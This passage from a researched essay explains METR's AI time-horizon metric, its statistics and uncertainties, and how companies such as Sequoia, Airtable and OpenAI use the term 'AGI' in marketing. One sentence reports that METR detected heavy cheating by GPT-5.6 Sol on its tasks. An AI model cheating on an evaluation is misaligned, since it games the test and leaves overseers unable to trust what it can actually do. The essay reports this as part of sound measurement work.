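- $b$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR fits a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, choosing the $h$ and $b$ that best match the model's results. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are $(h/t)^b$ for a task of length $t$. Doubling the length therefore divides the odds by $2^b$, whether the task goes from one minute to two or from one hour to two.

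The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate $q$:

$$t_q = h\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{1/b}$$

### Half the time is a low standard

The two horizons in Anson Ho's Epoch AI essay, about an hour at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%, are those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which led METR's chart in early 2025. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at 50% and 4 to 1 at 80%. The horizon shrinks by the same factor of four as the odds grow, so $b$ is 1. At a 99% success rate, the odds are 99 to 1, and the horizon would shrink from an hour to about 36 seconds.

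For GPT-5, METR's original figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*. The horizon now falls by a factor of about 5.5 when the odds rise by a factor of four, so

$$b = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(137/25)} \approx 0.8$$

and the 99% horizon comes out at about half a minute.

These results are very sensitive to the inputs. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's March 2026 figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the original tasks, which are about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that month, which may explain why each figure differs from Ho's by five minutes. These small changes more than tripled the 99% horizon.

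| Model and figures | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | $b$ | 99% horizon, if the curve holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as Ho gave them | 1 hour | 15 minutes | 1.0 | 36 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as of March 2026 | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 1.4 | About 2 minutes |
| GPT-5, original estimate | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.8 | About 30 seconds |

Read literally, the last column shows that GPT-5 was less reliable than the older Claude model on very short tasks. That is probably an artefact, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. In METR's note on the method's limitations, one of the paper's main authors points out that improving on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon by making the whole curve flatter.

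METR doesn't report 99% horizons. The note estimates that measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of set-up errors, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero. Ho also warned that the extrapolation was naive. It shows roughly how fast a horizon shrinks when fewer failures are acceptable, but the exact number of seconds means very little.

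So a system with a measured 15-minute horizon fails about half of the 15-minute tasks. With $b$ equal to 1, it would succeed at 80% of tasks that take just under four minutes and 20% of tasks that take an hour. Whether this is good enough depends on the job. If a programmer can quickly see whether a script works, a 50% success rate may save a lot of time. Some other tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because a mistake does serious harm or is hard to notice.

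"Half the time" is an average across tasks, and GPT-5's chance of success varied widely among tasks close to its horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users could rely on it for the first third only if they knew which tasks those were. Otherwise they would have to check everything.

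People fail too, which complicates the comparison with experts. Ho notes that METR's human testers succeeded at almost all of the four-second tasks but only about half of the one-hour ones. Many of these failures seem to have had little to do with difficulty, since some testers lacked the right expertise and METR's pay scheme rewarded giving up early to start another task. Still, METR only checks whether the AI did the task, not whether it did better than most experts.

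### Software tasks, timed on newcomers

A 15-minute horizon doesn't make a system a 15-minute AGI, mainly because the horizon is measured on so few kinds of work. Ho illustrates this with a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu, who applied a similar analysis to chess. It gave the computers of the early 1990s time horizons of hours or days, though the conversion from chess ratings to human time was speculative. Nobody would have called them one-day AGIs, because they could only play chess. METR's tasks are much more varied, but they are still a small part of what people do. By one measure Ho cites, even all the tasks people can do remotely make up only about 35% of tasks in the American economy.

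Horizons can be far shorter outside software. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, so a 15-minute software horizon would correspond to about 9 to 23 seconds of that work. At the time of Ho's essay, the best systems scored a little over 40% on OSWorld's two-minute computer tasks, even though the leading model had a software horizon of about an hour. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

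Even within programming, a task's length doesn't always predict how well a model will do. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs mentioned in the METR note. Price should be a reasonable proxy for hours of work, and the note's author still doesn't know why the expected correlation is missing.

The people METR times are also at a disadvantage compared with ordinary employees, because they know the field but have never seen the project. Suppose a billing program has a bug that its developer could fix in five minutes, but a contractor would need an hour, mostly to work out how the program is organised. METR would count this as a one-hour task. A system with a one-hour horizon would fix such a bug in about half of its attempts, and each success would save the developer about five minutes. METR recommends thinking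 of a two-hour task as what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

This is also a large part of Ho's answer to why people were still writing their own emails. He went through messages he had received and listed what an AI would have needed to know to answer them, such as whether he was interested in a possible job, when he was free, or what was said in an earlier conversation. Giving the AI access to a calendar would easily provide some of this information. Recording everyone's conversations is harder, because it would raise privacy and security problems and people would have to accept being recorded. The AI was probably already able to do the writing itself, which takes only a few minutes.

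Real work also tends to be messier. METR scored its tasks on 16 features that set ordinary work apart from benchmarks, such as an environment that changes during the task or results that no program can grade. Agents did worse on the messier tasks. In follow-up research, agents also scored substantially lower when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, which can pass code that is too badly organised for a team to use.

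METR can't easily solve this by writing more realistic tasks, because developers can train models on any task that a program can score. To avoid overestimating what models can do in practice, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, and those companies have far more money to spend on making tasks.

The horizon also isn't how long the agent runs. Agents work faster than people, partly because they write code in one go and need to look up less.

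| | 15-minute AGI (Ngo) | 50% time horizon of 15 minutes (METR) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Most cognitive tasks | Mostly software tasks with automatic scoring |
| People | Most experts in each field | Skilled contractors who are new to the project |
| What the AI has to do | Beat them when they get 15 minutes | Succeed about half the time at tasks that take them 15 minutes |
| Limit on the AI's own time | None | A limit on each run |

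Researchers could test Ngo's version with some of METR's methods. They would have to draw 15-minute tasks from many occupations, give them to the AI and to experts in each occupation, and have judges compare the results without knowing which were the AI's. The score would be the share of tasks on which the AI beat most of the experts. METR's software tasks would be a small part of the test, so an excellent result on them could not make up for poor results everywhere else.

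### How precise is the number?

METR's estimates have wide margins of error. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the METR note, the true figure could just as well be 3.5 hours as 6.5, and it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The intervals grew because the newest models could do nearly all the tasks, which left few hard ones to distinguish between them.

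The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizon. When METR enlarged its task set, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and an early GPT-4 version's fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, although the models had not changed. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to see how much the human times affect the horizons. Accounting for failed human attempts makes the horizons 28% to 47% longer, because tasks that some people fail are harder than the times from successful attempts suggest. If METR's testers were all unusually fast or all unusually slow, by about as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. The true horizon behind a measured 15 minutes could then be anywhere from about 6 to 35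 minutes.

Another problem is that 15 minutes is in the middle of the range where a small improvement in a model changes its time horizon most. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* used results for 26 AI systems to replace METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes three. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

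A model's cheating can also affect the estimates. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

### What the metric is good for

Most of these errors affect the trend much less than the individual numbers. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, growth from 5 minutes to an hour is really growth from 2.5 minutes to half an hour, which is still a factor of twelve. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. For example, METR might have used better programmers for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data.

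Kwa and colleagues found a seven-month doubling time for models since 2019. With the larger set of tasks, METR put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The METR note treats the rate as the main result and the horizon of any one model as secondary. Ho also thought that the seven-month doubling time mattered more than the one-hour horizon.

Measuring tasks by how long they take humans also has advantages. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord calls human time a "common currency" for very different kinds of tasks, and takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. Anyone can understand the difference between a five-minute job and a five-hour one, whereas most benchmark scores mean nothing to people who don't know the benchmark. Those scores also stop being informative as they approach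 100%, but researchers can always add longer jobs to a time-horizon test.

People have read far more into the chart than METR put there, perhaps because the unit is so easy to grasp. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who cite it as proof that AGI is near, pessimists who cite it as proof that disaster is near, and chief executives who have changed their companies' strategies because AI might eventually replace whole departments. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* finds a similar message in the screenshots that researchers and businesspeople share, that AI may soon replace a large share of the world's knowledge workers. The journalist Derek Thompson proposes a general rule that when a measure becomes a meme, it "gains in popularity what it forfeits in ...".

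METR has tried to correct these readings. It says on its website that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can do all the intellectual tasks a person can do in two hours, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate all jobs. It adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over. An agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so that each failure takes a person longer to sort out.

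The note connects horizons with AGI once, when it mentions "a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon". If a system can do everything people can do, there is no task length at which it starts to fail more often than not, so $h$ has no finite value. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, which is a reason to expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially at some stage. Forecasts depend heavily on when that happens and how much faster the growth becomes. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing one assumption about this moves the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

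If the argument is right, a finite horizon of any length shows that a system is not yet AGI in the full sense. But this depends on which people the system is compared with. METR's testers completed only about half of the one-hour tasks, so an AI that matched them would have a horizon of around an hour. The argument works better if the standard is a well-organised team with the right skills and enough time. Even an unlimited horizon would not show that a system is AGI, because a system that could complete software projects of any length might still be unable to understand a phone call.

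### A working week or a quarter of an hour?

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published an update with much longer tasks, and some that depend on judgment, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year had been 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. At the new rate, horizons would reach a working month (167 hours) around the middle of 2027, instead of in 2030 as the original trend had implied.

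The long tasks also have weaknesses. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates. It also isn't clear what a very long horizon would mean in practice, since people do most month-long projects with others. The METR note pointed out that the earlier tasks included no back-and-forth with a person. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year project alone, or only with a manager's regular feedback, and METR had no tasks for distinguishing these two cases.

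The models did worse on the tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new AI tests for its researchers, but its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. METR rated the test designs of models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", which is presumably a lower standard than being useful to METR. Judging an argument can take only a few minutes, so adding longer tasks does not address this weakness. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

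OpenAI's figures from its own research staff look less impressive than METR's. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

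Two months earlier, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, "including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days". The two statements are compatible, since a system can do some tasks that take several days and still fail at most three-hour tasks. But OpenAI's description gives no success rate, so it is not a time horizon.

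Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam estimates that the real time horizon at an 80% success rate is about 9 minutes at Google and 12 at OpenAI, or 16 after an adjustment. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are 41 times as long at Google and 33 times as long at OpenAI. By Naam's account, the AI 2027 scenario, a widely read forecast of rapid progress, is off by a factor of more than 100.

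The AI of autumn 2026 has a time horizon of about a week on METR's tasks at a 50% success rate, and about 15 minutes on OpenAI's everyday research tasks at an 80% success rate. Neither set of tasks includes nursing, negotiating or teaching. Hong found no model that met the standard for an employee, even on the research and writing that Epoch AI's staff do.

Naam's ratios compare the companies' figures with the horizons METR would be expected to find, not with horizons it measured. These estimates are based on the models' scores on Epoch AI's general index of benchmark results, which critics say may not be the right measure for this. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. Naam replies in part that Anthropic should publish comparable data, and calls its failure to do so irresponsible.

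Critics also suggested that some of the tasks might be impossible, which could make a big difference at high success rates. If one in ten of the tasks that researchers hand over were impossible, because a file is missing or the idea can't work, an agent would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. The required odds of success would be 8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. When $b$ is 1, that would cut the horizon in half, which is far less than a factor of 33.

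METR should have expected the gap, since it had long said that agents do worse on messy work and that newcomers are slower than staff. Naam also credits METR with trying to close the gap. The more important claim is that performance in practice is falling further behind the charts, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's success rates for two-to-four-hour tasks seem to support a different conclusion. They rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, which multiplies the odds of success by about 2.9. On METR's curve, that corresponds to a horizon about 2.9 times as long if $b$ is 1, and 3.7 times as long if $b$ is 0.8, as it was for GPT-5. A horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would grow by a factor of 3.8 over the same period. On this rough calculation, AI's horizon for real research is much shorter than METR's chart suggests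 but may be growing almost as fast, at least at around a 50% success rate. However, researchers may have given the agents different kinds of tasks in October than in March. If they assigned harder work as the agents improved, the true growth was faster, and if they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at, it was slower.

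## How do companies use the word when they sell products?

METR reports its time horizons with a set of tasks, a success rate and a margin of error. Companies that mention AGI when launching a product have generally offered much less, although customers and investors spend money based on what they read. In four cases between March 2025 and early 2026, companies' claims ranged from a hint of AGI to an outright declaration that it had arrived.

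### From "general agent" to "AGI is here"

In March 2025, the Chinese startup Monica launched Manus, an agent that operates websites much the way a person would. Its tagline was "a general AI agent", and people were soon talking about "glimpses of AGI". Belshaw, in *It errored out half an hour in*, quotes a TechCrunch reviewer who asked Manus to order a fried chicken sandwich. Manus crashed after about ten minutes, and on the second attempt it found a suitable sandwich but couldn't complete the order. The reviewer also asked for a business-class flight from New York to Japan, and Manus gave links to travel sites, some of which didn't work. It failed to book a restaurant table, and its attempt to build a fighting game ended in an error after half an hour.

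Other testers got better results. The policy analyst Dean Ball told the podcast ChinaTalk that OpenAI's rival agent, Operator, consistently failed to book a train ticket on Amtrak's website, while Manus succeeded on its first try. Another guest, Shawn Wang, reported that Manus consistently won in side-by-side tests. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because an agent can be better than its closest rival and still fail at most errands. Half a dozen errands are also too few to establish a success rate.

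Whether "general" was accurate depends on the standard. Manus would attempt almost any task, but so would the ChatGPT of 2023. Customers probably expected Manus to finish those tasks, especially since Monica also promised in the tagline that it "delivers results". Much of its breadth came from other companies' models, Anthropic's Claude and modified versions of the Chinese model Qwen. Monica mostly supplied the harness around them. In TechFinitive's *Manus proves Chinese can hype AI just as much as the US*, an engineering professor at Duke University calls Manus a "half finished product" designed to attract the money to finish it.

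Customers of other agents had similar complaints. Lazzaro (2025) reports in *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn't match the hype* that the research firm CB Insights surveyed more than 40 of them that month, and nearly half named reliability as a problem. Lazzaro also reports that Demis Hassabis explained the problem by comparing an agent's errors to compound interest. If an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it will get through 10 steps about 90% of the time, but 69 steps only half the time. A short demonstration can therefore go well even if the same agent usually fails at longer tasks.

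The Tokyo startup Integral AI gave a much fuller definition. In a December 2025 press release, it announced the "world's first AGI-capable model" and listed three criteria for AGI. The system must teach itself new skills in unfamiliar fields without existing datasets or human help. It must do so without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects, and it must use no more energy to learn a skill than a person would.

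The energy criterion is unusual and fairly easy to check. *The Silent AGI Breakthrough?*, an industry blog article, points out that a person learns to drive in a few hundred hours with a brain that runs on about 20 watts. Two hundred hours at 20 watts comes to 4 kilowatt-hours. This leaves out the years the person spent learning to see and move, which is Chollet's problem of prior knowledge again. Integral AI could have named a skill and published two numbers. Safety is harder to show, since even 300 runs without an accident would only suggest that accidents happen in fewer than about 1% of runs.

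The press release contains no measurements of either. It mentions robots that learned new skills without supervision, but doesn't specify which skills or how well they learned them. The blog, which is not a strong source, reports finding no paper, code or public access. It describes one demonstration, in which an agent explores a house and answers questions about it, as similar to research DeepMind had published years earlier.

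A month later, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital declared that AGI was "here, now". Its *2026: This is AGI* defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out", and concedes that this is imprecise. To do this, a system needs some knowledge, the ability to reason with it, and the ability to keep trying until it finds an answer. Sequoia thought coding agents had just acquired the last of these. But the definition doesn't specify what the system has to figure out, or how well it has to do so compared with a person.

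The main example in Sequoia's essay is an agent that looks for someone to represent a startup to outside programmers. It searches LinkedIn, then conference talks on YouTube, then Twitter, rules out people who are unlikely to change jobs, and drafts an email to the one candidate left. Sequoia reports that the agent ran for 31 minutes, but doesn't say whether the candidate replied or whether a good recruiter would have picked someone else.

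Sequoia then extends METR's trend and predicts that agents will "work reliably" on tasks that take experts a day by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037. But METR's trend is for a 50% success rate, which few people would call reliable. The 2028 forecast was too cautious at that rate, since by November 2026 the best models had reached tasks that take experts a working week, but it may still prove too optimistic by a stricter standard.

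Sequoia put "AGI" in the title but estimated near the end that current agents "can probably work reliably for ~30 minutes", so in effect it was announcing "30-minute AGI". The estimate is plausible if it refers to tasks that take people 30 minutes. The longest horizon METR had published by then was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. If that model's success rate fell with task length the way GPT-5's did, it would have succeeded at about 86% of METR's 30-minute tasks.

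Howie Liu, the head of the software company Airtable, introduced an agent platform called Hyperagent in a letter titled *AGI is here. Now harness it*. The letter appeared a few weeks after the launch of another Airtable product, Superagent, which Sacra's *Superagent Signals Airtable's AI Productization* dates to January 27, 2026. Liu doesn't define AGI, but he thinks its era has begun "for practical purposes", mainly because agents can now work for hours and the best engineers have mostly stopped writing code by hand. This conclusion helps Airtable sell Hyperagent, because if intelligence is "no longer the bottleneck", as Liu writes, then customers need a good harness, which is what Airtable is offering them.

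Airtable's case studies are more informative than the slogan. Hyperagent's *How Airtable's Data Team Built an Agent That Saves 200 Hours* describes an agent that answers employees' questions about company data, in one example within three minutes. The data team would need an extra 200 hours a week to do the same work by hand, or about five full-time jobs. But Airtable might never have hired people to do it, since employees ask more questions when the answers are quick and free. Another Hyperagent case study describes a weekly finance report that used to take five hours and now takes minutes.

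Neither figure is a success rate. Liu's letter describes a feature that scores every run with a separate AI judge, so Airtable presumably has success rates and could publish them. AI Tools SME's *Hyperagent AI Agent Review*, last updated after a test in May 2026, answers "100%" when asked whether the product could replace a basic virtual assistant. The reviewer earns money from affiliate links. Even if the answer is right, replacing a basic virtual assistant is a much lower standard than any of the main definitions of AGI.

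### How a qualified label misleads

In "15-minute AGI", the qualifier "15-minute" limits the promise of "AGI", as "-capable" does in "AGI-capable". Such a phrase may be accurate as a whole, but people drop the qualifier when they repeat it.

Dropping an adjective often does no harm, because many adjectives only narrow a noun. Someone who bought a small car did buy a car. Other adjectives cancel the noun. A toy gun is not a gun, so a newspaper that shortened "man carried toy gun" to "man carried gun" would be printing something false. The grammar is the same in both cases, and readers can tell them apart only because they already know about cars and toys.

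Whether a "15-minute AGI" is AGI depends on what the phrase means. It is if the phrase means an AGI that can run for only 15 minutes at a time, but not if it means a coding agent with a 15-minute time horizon. Ngo's sense is somewhere between the two. The system is broad, but it might lose to experts at nearly everything that takes them a day, so whether it counts as AGI depends on the reader's own definition.

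The first reading is more natural in everyday English. In a phrase like "a 15-minute speech," the number of minutes usually describes how long something takes or lasts, and it doesn't cast doubt on whether it is a speech. Readers who have never heard of Ngo or METR will therefore tend to assume that the AGI is real and that only its duration is limited.

"AGI-capable" has a similar problem. A 4K-capable television can show 4K pictures today, but Integral AI called its model "still in its infancy" and wrote of scaling it up, so it seems to have meant that the model could become AGI. HostZealot's headline, *Japanese Startup Claims Creation of AGI*, dropped the distinction. After interviewing the company's head, Danaylov (2025) wrote in *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?* that AGI "may have just arrived — or at least the foundation of it", which allows for both meanings.

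A hedge is even easier to lose when it is in a separate sentence. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with some carefully qualified remarks about AGI. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) predicted that every headline would be "Welcome to the AGI era", and Axios used the line in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Definitions get lost in the same way. JLW Newsletter's *Artificial General Intelligence* lists Sequoia's 2026, Dario Amodei's 2027 and Demis Hassabis's five to ten years as predictions of the same event. But Sequoia meant agents that can figure things out. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and was predicting "powerful AI".

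### Reasons to use the word, and to avoid it

The most obvious reason companies use the word is money. Rohit Krishnan, another guest on ChinaTalk, argued that investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion because it wanted to build AGI, and that the best researchers wanted to build it too. He thought many of them would quit if their employer told them to work on agents for a while instead. OpenAI's head of sales also called her team "AGI Sherpas".

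An anonymous AI researcher jokes in yam News' *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026) that for venture capitalists, AGI is whatever gets one of their companies valued at $10 billion. Suppliers have an interest too. Jensen Huang of Nvidia announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and Open Magazine's *Jensen Huang says ‘AGI has arrived’ after OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* pointed out that Nvidia makes much of the hardware such models run on.

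The word doesn't guarantee attention, though. According to *The Silent AGI Breakthrough?*, Integral AI's announcement on Twitter had about 565 views when a YouTuber covered it. Goldman reported more than six million views for a post by the head of Cursor, who wrote that his agents' web browser "kind of works". Cursor was far better known, so the comparison isn't fair, but its post shows that a company can admit to a half-working product and still go viral.

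Investors don't insist on the word either. AMI Labs, which builds "world models" that predict how physical surroundings will change, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Sacra's *AMI Labs*. Its head, Alexandre LeBrun, opposes the use of "AGI" and told reporters that the company doesn't chase labels. His co-founder Yann LeCun had already objected to the term when he worked at Meta. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called it "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is quite specialised, and said he preferred "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI.

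Avoiding the word can also be a commercial decision. yam News suggests that LeBrun's position may help present AMI Labs as the scientific alternative to its competitors. The outlet also reports that some researchers think the term has unhelpful associations with science fiction, fears about human survival and the prospect of regulation. These associations do not help companies sell software.

A company that has used the word may later want to drop it. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by that summer he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term". Goldman attributes the industry's change of mood partly to GPT-5, which launched that August and disappointed people who had expected a breakthrough. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, suspected that Altman was trying to avoid regulation, and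 compared him to a cocaine salesman who says it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug.

Both explanations could be true. Altman's retreat didn't last. According to TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he later told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", then said a few days afterwards that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one".

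OpenAI also had a reason to use the word without defining it precisely. Goldman cites a Wired report that people inside the company debated whether a paper on measuring AI progress would make it harder to declare AGI later, at a time when doing so would have restricted Microsoft's access to new technology.

### When the label is fair

Someone who states a simple definition can reasonably use "AGI" as shorthand for it. In *I Think AGI Just Happened*, Miessler (2026) applies the term to Anthropic's product Claude Tag and defines AGI as an AI system "that can replace an average knowledge worker". Critics may find this standard too low or doubt that Claude Tag meets it, but the claim is clear, and an employer could test it.

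The February 2026 post *AGI is Here* also starts with a list of criteria, including the ability to plan and to achieve goals, which it presents as what its author would probably have said in 2018. Anyone who reconstructs old criteria after seeing the new models may unconsciously adjust them to fit. Forrester avoided this problem by publishing its three criteria in August 2025, 13 months before it applied them to GPT-6 Astra. It found the model just over the threshold on two of them.

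Even so, Forrester's label, "competent AGI", is easy to misread. For Morris and colleagues, a Competent AGI is a type of AGI that at least matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Forrester uses the label for a system that works effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". That definition largely drops the requirement of generality, because a system that works in one domain is narrow AI.

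Claiming "15-minute AGI" is more modest than claiming "AGI is here". A company that advertised "15-minute AGI" and cited *Clarifying and predicting AGI* would be admitting that its system might lose to experts who had more time, and critics could hold it to Ngo's definition. But within 15 minutes, the system would still have to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks, and none of the four announcements came close to showing this. An agent could easily be AGI by Sequoia's definition without being a 15-minute AGI by Ngo's.

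### What would make an announcement checkable?

A company that wants outsiders to be able to check its claim needs to publish at least these details:

| Detail | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Tasks | What they are, who chose them and how, and how long they take people |
| Human comparison | Who the people were, how experienced they were, and what time and tools they had |
| Success rate | The share of tasks the system completed, who judged them and by what standard |
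| Supervision | How often a person helped, restarted the system or chose between several attempts |
| Cost | The price per attempt, including failures, and the time it takes to check the results |

A success rate is more precise when it is based on more tasks. If an agent completes 12 out of 20, its score is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. A company should also test the agent on tasks that its developers have never seen.

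Supervision can change the result even when nobody touches the agent while it works, because a person can run it several times and keep the best attempt. If an agent succeeds in one attempt out of five and the attempts are independent, ten runs will include at least one success about 89% of the time. A video of that success would be genuine, but a customer who ran the agent once would probably see it fail.

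Checking an agent's work can cost more than running the agent. Suppose a professional earns $40 an hour, so a 15-minute task costs $10. An agent costs $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time, and the professional needs five minutes, or $3.33, to check each result. A success then takes two attempts on average and costs $10.67, slightly more than having the professional do the task. If the agent succeeded 80% of the time, the cost would fall to $6.67.

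With these details, a company could replace "15-minute AGI" with something like this: "We drew 500 tasks at random from 50 office jobs. Each takes an experienced professional about 15 minutes. Our agent did better than most of the professionals on 58% of the tasks, in one attempt and without help, at $2 per task plus five minutes of checking." Critics could still object that 50 office jobs don't cover most cognitive tasks, but the company could answer by adding more jobs.

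## Has AGI already arrived?

Nobody published figures of that kind when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Within four days, OpenAI's president and the head of its main chip supplier had both said AGI was here. Astra is still a useful test case because outside evaluators tested it immediately and both sides of the argument were discussing the same model.

### What Brockman and Huang said

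At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hedged on whether AGI had arrived. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he told reporters, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, but Axios reported that he left users to decide whether Astra met their own definition. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that Brockman had once expected AGI to come in one big moment and now thought it had come in bits and pieces. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that no contract depended on the term any more and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Siegler recounts.

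He was even vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". His closest thing to a criterion was whether a system behaves as one would expect of a real AI, which can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He didn't mind whether it did so by changing its internal settings or by keeping a file of notes. He therefore took a position on the expert with no memory, but didn't offer a test for AGI.

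On September 6, Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote on X, without qualification, "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and Huang's post also promised 400,000 more Nvidia chips. OpenAI's launch posts listed benchmark results and didn't use the term "AGI". On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting voluntary slowdowns.

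The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, according to Fortune (2026). Huang obviously did, which is a reason to check the claim but not evidence that it is false. Forrester also quotes Marcus's complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

Huang had defined AGI six months earlier, when he first announced it. Kahn (2026) covered that March announcement in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* By R&D World's account, Huang meant an agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, which briefly goes viral and then fades. He said there was no chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia. If AGI already existed in March by this modest standard, it can't also have arrived with Astra, so Huang must have raised his standard in between or forgotten the first announcement.

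### Which tests did Astra take?

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which is associated with the annual AGI conferences, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) begins by noting that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It adds that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

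Astra had no results on some of the classic tests. The AGI Society cites only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain by how they built it. Its list of proposed tests also includes several that nobody could complete in a week with a model that has no body. The coffee test requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, the robot student test requires it to enrol at a university and earn a degree, and Nilsson's employment test requires it to do the jobs that people are paid to do.

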